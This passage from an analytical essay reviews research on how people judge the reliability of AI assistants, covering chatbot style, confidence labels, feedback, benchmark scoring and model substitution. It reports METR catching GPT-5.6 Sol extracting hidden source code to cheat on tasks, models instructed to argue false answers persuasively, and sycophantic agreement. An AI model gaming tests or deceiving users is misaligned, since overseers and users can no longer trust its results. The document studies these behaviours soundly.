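Chatbots can also seem credible because they talk like people. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether this makes users more likely to believe false information. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, according to the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Each participant chose a question from a prepared list, and the assistant gave a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

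Participants found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by a weakening of the usual belief that machines lack human intuition. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's own question. Style was no guide to accuracy in the experiment, because the answers were false in both versions. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that a friendly style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. It might make them believe both more readily, which would help them whenever the assistant was right. (The researchers also offered some participants a way to verify the answer, which lowered trust only among those who used it.)

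A provider can choose its assistant's style separately from what the model knows about medicine or contracts. The owner should give the style no weight unless she knows that only careful providers make their assistants friendly.

### Stated accuracy and stated confidence

Colombatto and Fleming suggest that designers could correct inflated impressions by telling users how accurate a system is overall. This would help only if the figure were true, because people respond to stated accuracy before they can check it. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach showed this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). They had laypeople predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model, and gave them randomly assigned figures for its accuracy. Participants followed the model more when the figure was higher, even though the advice was no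 better. The stated figure had less influence once they had seen how the model performed.

Confident advisers have a similar advantage when nobody can see their results. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun studied how people judge human advisers. When participants learned how accurate the advisers had been, confidence helped those who were right, but confident advisers who were wrong lost credibility. When information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying the performance data of more confident advisers. Confidence can therefore discourage scrutiny. An owner whose assistant says it is certain about the termination clause may be less inclined to pay a lawyer to check it, even though that check would show her whether the assistant's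 certainty was justified.

AI systems can also attach a confidence label to each piece of advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a supposed AI system, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice so that half of it was correct. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

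Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label well calibrated if it is high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on average when its labels were well calibrated, but by only 2 points when they were badly calibrated. Wrong advice labelled high confidence led people to abandon correct answers, and right advice labelled low confidence led them to keep incorrect ones.

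Every participant used the same system, whose confidence labels were well calibrated on eight puzzles, badly calibrated on seven and noncommittal on five. A high or low label was therefore barely more reliable than a coin toss. The experiment shows that people act on confidence labels from a system they don't know, and benefit when the labels happen to be right. It does not show how much they would gain from a system whose labels were usually right. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference in results between well and badly calibrated labels may come from the puzzles themselves.

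Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the labels were well calibrated (2.21 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label didn't fit the advice. That is possible, since they had already worked on each puzzle, but it would be little help to someone who cannot read the contract herself. The confidence level on the label made a bigger difference. Advice labelled high-confidence scored 2.48 for usefulness, and advice labelled low-confidence scored 1.87.

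Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which exaggerating an AI system's confidence sometimes helped people make better decisions, because people do not use probabilities as well as they could. To exaggerate by the right amount, a designer would need to know how often the system is right and how much its users discount its advice. Users who don't know whether the designer has exaggerated the system's confidence cannot tell what the confidence label means.

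### Popularity and the developer's name

Users can also look beyond the answer to who made the system and how many people use it. For *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Most thought, based on their own experience, that it was right nine or ten times out of ten. But three who knew little about birds admitted they could not really judge. One of them said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect", and added that they would not know enough to notice mistakes.

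Another of the three assumed that an app with so many users must be fairly accurate. Fourteen of the 20 knew that Merlin came from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected centre for bird research. The lab's reputation gave participants faith in the app even though they didn't know how it worked. One trusted it because the lab's other work was excellent.

Their trust seems to have been justified. Kim and colleagues cite a developer's statement from 2016 that the app was about 90% accurate on good photos, and expect it has improved since. But they interviewed only people who had kept using the app, and anyone who had found it unreliable would probably have stopped. Twenty interviews can show what reasons people give for their trust, but not how common each reason is or how often it misleads them.

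Popularity is good evidence of accuracy if users can recognise mistakes and stop using an app because of them. Suppose half of all apps of some kind are accurate. If users notice errors, perhaps 40% of the accurate apps become popular and only 10% of the inaccurate ones, so four out of five popular apps are accurate. If users can't notice errors, popularity depends on price and advertising, and perhaps 25% of both accurate and inaccurate apps become popular, so a popular app is no more likely to be accurate than any other.

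Merlin is probably closer to the first case. Many of its users know birds well and can often check the app's answer by looking at the bird. A beginner who trusts the app because it is popular benefits from their judgement. A contract assistant's popularity among a million users who cannot read contracts is much weaker evidence, because those users cannot check its answers. It would be stronger evidence if a few hundred contract lawyers had compared its answers with their own and continued to use it.

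A developer's reputation is most informative when it was earned on the same kind of task. The Cornell Lab is known for its work on birds, and experienced birdwatchers can judge whether it deserves that reputation. The Lab can also recognize when its own app is wrong. A large AI company may be famous for a chatbot that writes good emails and working code. That is a reason to expect competent engineering, but only weak evidence that the company's AI can handle supplier contracts. The company's name is more useful for ruling out crude fraud.

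Even a good reputation is a better guide to ordinary cases than to unusual ones, and Merlin's users seemed to understand this. They trusted the app in general but did not accept all its identifications. Some checked its suggestions against reference photos or doubted them when the species was rare in their area. A few refused to record a bird they could not confirm. Kim and colleagues also asked users whether they would recommend the app to a vet treating a sick bird that neither the user nor the vet could identify. Several were sceptical, and one pointed out that the developers had probably not trained the app on sick birds.

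These users sensibly relied on name and popularity when trying a free app for a hobby in which a mistake usually meant disappointment, and wanted more evidence when the stakes were higher. The firm owner could likewise choose which assistant to try first on a routine lease based on a respected name. But that name gives her much less reason to rely on the assistant's reading of an unusual liability clause that could bankrupt her.

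## Experiments on repeated use: what people learn with and without feedback

After a few months with an assistant, the firm owner has read perhaps a hundred of its answers and no longer has to judge it by its name and tone. Theories of reputation assume that such experience changes what users believe, because they notice at least some failures. Researchers have tested this by having people use the same AI adviser several times in a row. In some experiments participants learned the right answer after each round, while in others they never did, which is closer to the owner's position.

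### Advisers with perfect and hopeless records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first gave psychology students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Intuition was little help, and the students got only 49% right.

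Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was really OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each question, the researchers assigned it an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as it could, and allowed it to say false things. The students knew only that the advisor might not always be correct. To give the advisor a track record, the researchers had it defend the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, it defended the answer that the student had originally rejected, and the researchers counted how many students switched to that answer.

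In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. Because the two ran at different times, the researchers repeated them as a single experiment, randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. About half of these students had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The researchers also made it much harder for the adviser to persuade students on the last question. In the first two experiments, this was a question the student felt unsure about. In the repeat, it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

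| Experiment | Feedback | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser right half the time | Switched, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Replication, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Replication, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Replication, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
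| Replication, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

With feedback, a bad record cost the adviser much of its influence. Without feedback the record made no detectable difference. Students followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four about as readily as one that had been right every time. (The gap between 48% and 38% in the replication could easily be chance.)

Even with feedback, many students did not act on what they had learned. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still switched to its answer. Some of that was indecision, since they had been unsure about the question to begin with, but Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 40% would have switched by chance. The adviser had been instructed to mislead the students, but they thought honest mistakes were about equally likely to explain its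 wrong answers.

The 95% for the adviser with the perfect record is easier to defend, because someone who has seen an adviser get four difficult questions right has good reason to accept its fifth answer. But the researchers made that answer false about half the time, and when it was, 96% of the students in this group accepted it. In the replication, two thirds gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. A track record is evidence about the next answer only if whatever produced the earlier answers also produces the next one. The students could not see that this had changed, and the owner would not see it either if her provider replaced the model.

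The students could learn something from four conversations because the advisers were so different. Real assistants are more alike, and if even ten correct answers in a row hardly distinguish a very good one from a mediocre one, users would learn even less from four.

### A comparison with human advisers

A fourth experiment used American adults recruited online instead of students, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everybody got feedback.

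Over all five rounds, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, the figures were already 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for human advisers. By the last conversation, the adviser's record made a much larger difference for GPT-5 (90% with a perfect record, 55% with a mixed one) than for human advisers (51% and 45%).

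The human advisers in this comparison were laypeople, not experts, and the researchers told them which answer to defend, often one they had themselves rejected. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When they defended a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a partner that Mount Everest was not even a mile tall. An adviser who turns out to be right after an explanation like that may get little credit. A solicitor defending her own reading of a contract would probably gain much more from a good record.

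The fourth experiment also tested whether people come to trust an AI adviser gradually. Participants already followed GPT-5 so often in the first conversation that there was little room for an increase, and the rise from 83% to 90% for an adviser with a perfect record could be chance. That comparison is slightly biased against finding an increase, because the adviser defended true answers more often in the first round than in the last. With a fairer baseline, the increase was from 74% to 90%, but Jones and colleagues added that comparison after planning the study. Reliance fell when the adviser had a mixed record, and it mostly stayed the same in the experiments without feedback.

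### True claims were more persuasive at first

Before an adviser has any record, people might still be able to spot a false claim from the argument itself. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, students who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was defending the truth and 57% of the time when it was not. Yet students who had resisted several false arguments from the same adviser, and had no feedback, followed it in the last conversation as often as anyone else. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The students without feedback did remember something about the adviser's accuracy. When asked afterwards how often it had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 3.0 for the one that had always been right and 4.0 for the one that had always been wrong.

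The advantage of true claims depends on how confident listeners already are in their own answers. When Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments, they found that true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones to people who had been 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive to people who had been 50% confident. True claims had no advantage when the adviser gave only a one-line hint, so the benefit seems to come from hearing an argument and being able to find fault with it. A person who asks an assistant about a clause she does not understand is least able to do that. Confidence is also unreliable, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

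Participants who described themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary use. Except in the fourth experiment, which had no group without feedback, the participants were students at one American university. They earned nothing for right answers and had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas the owner may use her assistant for years. The adviser was the most artificial feature, since an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend a false answer and may hedge, contradict itself or back down under questioning when it is wrong. GPT-4.5 conceded in only about 5% of its conversations, partly because the researchers had adjusted the prompt to discourage conceding. An adviser that is always wrong is also rarer than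 one that is occasionally wrong. However, an assistant that misreads a clause by mistake may argue for its reading just as fluently, and the owner has no other sign that it is wrong.

### Why people in earlier studies learned without feedback

Psychologists had reported the opposite result for human advice. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people when historical events happened, such as the signing of the US constitution. Advisers gave a year and a range. According to Jones and colleagues, participants could adjust to the quality of this advice without seeing the right dates, and Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested three ways they might have done so. Participants could tell that an adviser did not know the answer if the range was very wide, such as 1100 to 2020, or if the year was clearly wrong, such as 1450. They could also credit an adviser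 with some knowledge if the year was close to the date most people vaguely remember, such as 1778.

Anyone with a vague idea of the truth can therefore tell roughly how wrong a numerical answer is. A "yes" or "no" is much harder to judge, and the AI adviser could also explain away an implausible one. Contract questions can call for either kind of answer. The owner will realise that the assistant is wrong if it tells her that her notice period is 40 years, but nothing in the answer will make her suspicious if it tells her that she may leave after a year. She can judge the assistant a little better by asking for figures and dates where she has some idea what to expect.

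In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021), Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung found that participants who received no feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. That works if the participants are usually right, because a good adviser will then agree with them more often than a poor one.

Jones and colleagues removed this cue. They built the adviser's record from four questions that each student had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Without feedback, a student would see either adviser agree with her half the time, and only the quality of the arguments would differ.

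The studies' findings are compatible. People can tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback when they know enough to recognise a good answer, but not when their own answers would be no better than chance. The later experiments show how badly people can do in the second case, but not how common that case is among users.

### When agreement is a good substitute for accuracy

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited* (2021), Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found that when people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju note in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) that such shortcuts can lead people to rely on a model too much or too little.

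A constructed example shows when the shortcut works. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the user and the assistant make their mistakes independently. If the user is right with probability q on the questions she feels sure about, and the assistant is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

| How often the user's confident answers are right | Agreement with an assistant that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with one that is right 60% of the time |
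|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 55% | 54% | 51% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |

In the first row, the owner can easily tell the assistants apart by how often they agree with her. She may be in that position with delivery dates and payment terms, which she deals with every week. In the second row, she would need hundreds of questions to tell them apart. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were in roughly this position, given how many of their confident answers were wrong. In the third row, she has a firm misconception, for instance about when a verbal promise binds a supplier, and the worse assistant agrees with her more often.

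The formula also assumes that the assistant has no information about her view. A sycophantic assistant that infers her view from how she asks will agree with her nearly every time and look better than either assistant in the table. She can avoid this by asking before she reveals her own reading. Even then, agreement on the clauses she understands measures the assistant's accuracy only on those clauses, which are probably easier than the ones she wanted help with.

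### How far people revise their beliefs when they see outcomes

Suppose now that the owner does get feedback, perhaps because her lawyer reviews each contract a day later. How much should one mistake change her opinion? The standard answer treats her starting opinion as a number of imagined past cases. If she thinks the assistant is right 60% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if she had seen nine cases, one mistake should lower her estimate to:

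(9 × 0.6 + 0) ÷ (9 + 1) = 54%

A correct answer should raise it to 64%.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared 240 people with this benchmark. The researchers first measured how firmly participants held their starting opinions by asking what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Participants then corrected grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each. They could do the task themselves or leave it to a simulated AI, which was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. After every round they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

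On average, people moved in the correct direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. In the example, a single mistake would lower the owner's estimate from 60% to 57%. If the assistant got three of the next ten answers right, her estimate would fall to 44% under the benchmark, but only to about 52% if she updated half as much. This comparison is stronger evidence than most of its kind because the benchmark came from people's own earlier predictions of how they would react.

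The half rate is an average of two very different kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that 67% of the time people gave exactly the same estimate after feedback as before it. When an estimate did change, it moved on average by about 95% of the benchmark amount. The 95% figure somewhat overstates how well people updated, because it excludes the times they should have changed their estimate and didn't. Estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was surprising, so a failure was most likely to change the estimate of someone who expected success.

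Participants may have changed their beliefs without changing their estimates. Someone whose belief slipped from 70% to 68% may not have bothered to move the slider, and answering the same question for thirty rounds is tiring. But some people never changed an estimate in all thirty rounds, and they did not become more accurate. Their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average at the end of each task, the same as at the start. Those who changed at least one estimate started about equally far off and ended 21 points off. Both papers describe the same 240 people, so the second explains the first paper's results but does not independently confirm them.

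Because people update slowly, their first expectations matter, and these differ a lot from person to person. Participants' first estimates, made before they had seen the AI do anything, rose by about eight percentage points for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Two partners in the same firm could watch the assistant handle the same ten contracts and still disagree about its abilities, mostly because they disagreed beforehand.

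### Correcting for an overconfident system

A user who sees outcomes can also learn what a particular system's confidence figures mean. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence. In each of 50 trials, participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the outcome. The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants had only the AI's stated confidence to guide them.

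The AI was right half the time in every version of the experiment, but the versions differed in how its stated confidence related to its accuracy. In the ordinary version, it was usually right when it stated more than 50% confidence. That threshold was about 75% in the overconfident version and about 25% in the underconfident version. In a reversed version, low confidence went with right answers and high confidence with wrong ones.

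| Version | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. By the last rounds, they did as well as people using a normally calibrated AI. People had much more trouble with the reversed confidence signal. In the last twenty rounds, 44% of the participants in that group still got 60% or less right, compared with fewer than 15% in any other group. Most of those who did this badly seem to have stopped using the confidence figure without working out that they should read it backwards.

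This is the field's most encouraging result for users, but it depends on feedback and an unusually good signal. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. The AI's confidence would have an AUROC above 0.99, whereas the coding agents that reviewed their own repairs in tests by Kaddour and colleagues scored between 0.51 and 0.64. Experience can teach a user to correct for overconfidence, but it cannot make up for confidence that doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

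Learning would also take longer outside the laboratory. An AI that is wrong half the time makes 25 errors in 50 rounds, while an assistant that is right 90% of the time makes about five. An owner who asks one contract question a week would need most of a year to see those five.

### Distrust that outlasts its cause

Confident errors can do lasting damage to users' trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw each question with the system's answer and stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the outcome. The researchers invented questions about fictional paintings and vaults after participants in a trial version looked up the answers to real questions.

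For one group, the system's confidence was a reasonable guide throughout. For a second group, it was a reasonable guide for the first ten answers, then the system gave five wrong answers in a row with at least 70% confidence before returning to normal. The second group bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents for the first. After the five wrong answers, they also earned less, about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five correct answers given with very low confidence reduced people's bets less, but earnings afterwards were almost as low, at 4.2 cents.

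People's judgment recovered more fully than their bets. In the last 20 questions, at least 25 questions after the bad run had ended, people who had experienced it judged the answers almost as well as the others did (90% correct compared with 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents compared with 6.8). After a single confident error, the drop in bets was small enough to be chance. Longer bad runs reduced earnings more, and people who saw nine confident errors earned little more than half as much afterwards as those who saw none.

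Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the system. But people could also bet that the system was wrong, so the bet measures how sure they were of their own judgement. Their caution was reasonable, because by the fifteenth question a third of what they had seen was misleading, and nobody had told them that the problem was over. In the experiment it was over, so caution cost them money. A user of a real assistant can't know whether a run of confident errors came from a faulty version that the provider has since replaced or from a weakness that will return.

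This long memory is compatible with the finding that people react too little to outcomes, because someone who revises her opinion slowly will also be slow to restore it. Five confident errors in quick succession are strong enough evidence to change even her opinion, while each ordinary success that follows is weak evidence in the other direction. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since one recorded estimates and the other bets, but in both, users' opinions lagged behind the system's current performance, whether it had improved or worsened.

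### From one task to another

Most people use the same assistant to write emails, plan holidays and read contracts, but they see clear outcomes for only some of these tasks. They may judge how well it reads contracts by how well it writes emails.

Participants who corrected grammar, planned trips and answered picture questions carried their impression of the AI from one task to the next. For every ten percentage points more accurate they thought the AI was at the end of one task, they expected it to be three to four points more accurate at the start of the next. For example, a user who comes to rate an assistant's emails at 90% instead of 60% would expect its contract reading to be about 9 to 13 points better, without having seen it read a contract. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for a person's final opinion of the AI on one task, its real accuracy on that task did not help predict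 what that person expected on the next.

Biswas and colleagues regard this carry-over as a bias, arguing that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That seems too strict. Language models that are good at one kind of text are often good at others, and a provider that has fixed one fault may have fixed more, so some carry-over is reasonable when a user knows nothing else. It misled people in the experiment because the researchers had set the three accuracy levels separately, at 30%, 60% and 90%. A real user doesn't know how closely the assistant's skills are related, so she can't tell whether carrying over three points in ten is too much.

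Distrust also spreads from one type of task to another. In another version of the betting game, the system made its confident errors only on trivia questions or only on mathematics. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other. A user who catches the assistant inventing a restaurant may therefore stop using it for contract summaries, which it does well.

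Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these inferences on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people changed their expectations about a model's performance on one question after seeing it answer another. People generalised in consistent, predictable ways, but the models' successes and failures did not always match those expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

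When an AI model does a task well, people give it more tasks, including some that look easier to them but are not easier for the model. If a junior lawyer can explain a complicated indemnity, it is safe to assume he can also count the days in a notice period. A user may assume the same of an AI assistant that has explained the indemnity well, and ask it to work out when the notice period ends without checking the date.

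## Published records: benchmark figures, incident reports and legal duties

Besides her own experience, the firm owner can use published records, which can partly replace the performance history she can't see. Testers who know the right answers have measured the same models on thousands of tasks, companies have published accounts of some of their failures, and regulators have occasionally made a seller justify an accuracy claim. To use such a record, she has to find out who did the testing and how, whether the tasks were like hers, whether her assistant is still the system that was tested, and whether she would have heard about failures.

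### Who measured, and how

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, confirms that figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but also reports a score of 62.7%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, while its best score under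 the Standard harness was 62.7%, at the maximum reasoning setting.

Both scores are genuine. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and the other shows what the model can do with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. Comparing one model's Standard score with another model's score on the other harness is misleading. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra still had a very large lead, 62.7% to 7.8%. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, since in July it had described the effect on Sol's scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A contract assistant built on Astra would have yet another harness, written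 by its vendor, and its performance could differ from both scores.

Scoring rules can matter even more. The research nonprofit METR estimates AI models' "time horizons". A 50% time horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about ten hours. It does not measure how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

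When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours if it leaves them out (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these numbers robust. Also, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its test suite would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

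The owner should prefer the 11.3-hour estimate, because she wants the assistant to read the contract, not just appear to have read it. Even so, the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is far too often for a liability clause.

METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

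Benchmark tests are sometimes faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which Barkan and colleagues used to study models' forecasts, is a set of 500 software repair problems. A repair counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

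That makes 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best scores had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models from three companies had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. When given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the official fix word for word. Nobody can tell from a score how much faulty tests lowered it or leaked answers raised it.

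OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. Kaddour and colleagues had used 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks when they found models overconfident about their own repairs, so some of the failures they recorded may have been good repairs. In the extreme case where 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and every model solved all 30 without getting credit, the success rates of GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would rise to 65%, 52% and 57%. All three would still be overconfident, because their average forecasts were 73%, 77% and 61%.

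### Whether the tasks resemble the user's

A careful measurement can still be a poor guide if the user's cases differ from those in the test. A well-known example from medicine predates today's chatbots. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offered a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

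In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had the condition. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it. In 2022, according to the medical news site STAT, the company changed how the model defined sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records first. This advice implies that accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

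In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues also found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only the predictions it made before doctors had begun treatment. Later warnings are of little use because the doctors have already acted. Part of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the doctors' own suspicions, which appear in the records as orders for tests and drugs.

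An accurately reported benchmark score can also overstate how well an assistant will answer a user's questions about contracts. Suppose an assistant reads 95% of routine clauses correctly and 60% of unusual ones. On a benchmark where nine clauses in ten are routine, it would score 91.5%. If the owner understands most routine clauses herself and asks mainly about the ones that puzzle her, perhaps 70% of her questions will concern unusual clauses, and the assistant will be right about 70% of the time. She therefore needs to know what kinds of clause the benchmark contains, which an overall score doesn't show.

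### Whether the system has changed since the test

A benchmark score describes a model as it ran on the day of the test. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the models. One fault sent requests to servers meant for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change on 29 August. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up requests tended to go there too. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make a model skip the most probable next word.

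Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. Anthropic says this was because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and because privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults' effects also varied by service. At its peak, the routing fault affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and an even smaller share on Google's. The complaints began in early August, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the entry on its public status page, records the problem as resolved on 17 September. So for at least a month, some people who looked up Sonnet 4's scores were getting worse answers than the tested model would have given.

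In spring 2026, changes to the product built around the models gave Claude Code users worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered performance by 3% in one later evaluation. Anthropic had undone all three by 20 April. The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, so a researcher who tested the same models that way would have found nothing wrong.

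Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. It lowered the reasoning setting, expecting answers to be only slightly worse and much faster, and reversed the change when users said they preferred better answers.

### Audits of which model an interface serves

A seller can also change the model deliberately. Large models cost more to run, so a seller that charges for a large model can save money by using a smaller one without telling users. Researchers call this model substitution.

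In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resold access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints (addresses at which a program can reach a particular model) from three of the services. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and another three differed substantially from the official models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% of the time through the resellers.

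Zhang and colleagues note that their identity test supports the suspicion of substitution but does not prove it, and they don't extend their results to the other 14 services. The results also aren't evidence against official subscriptions. But a user who buys cheap access through an unknown intermediary has little reason to assume the named model's published scores apply to what she gets.

Asking a model what it is does not help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told models from three other developers that they were Llama, made by Meta, and most then identified themselves as Llama. Models gave correct answers to questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time.

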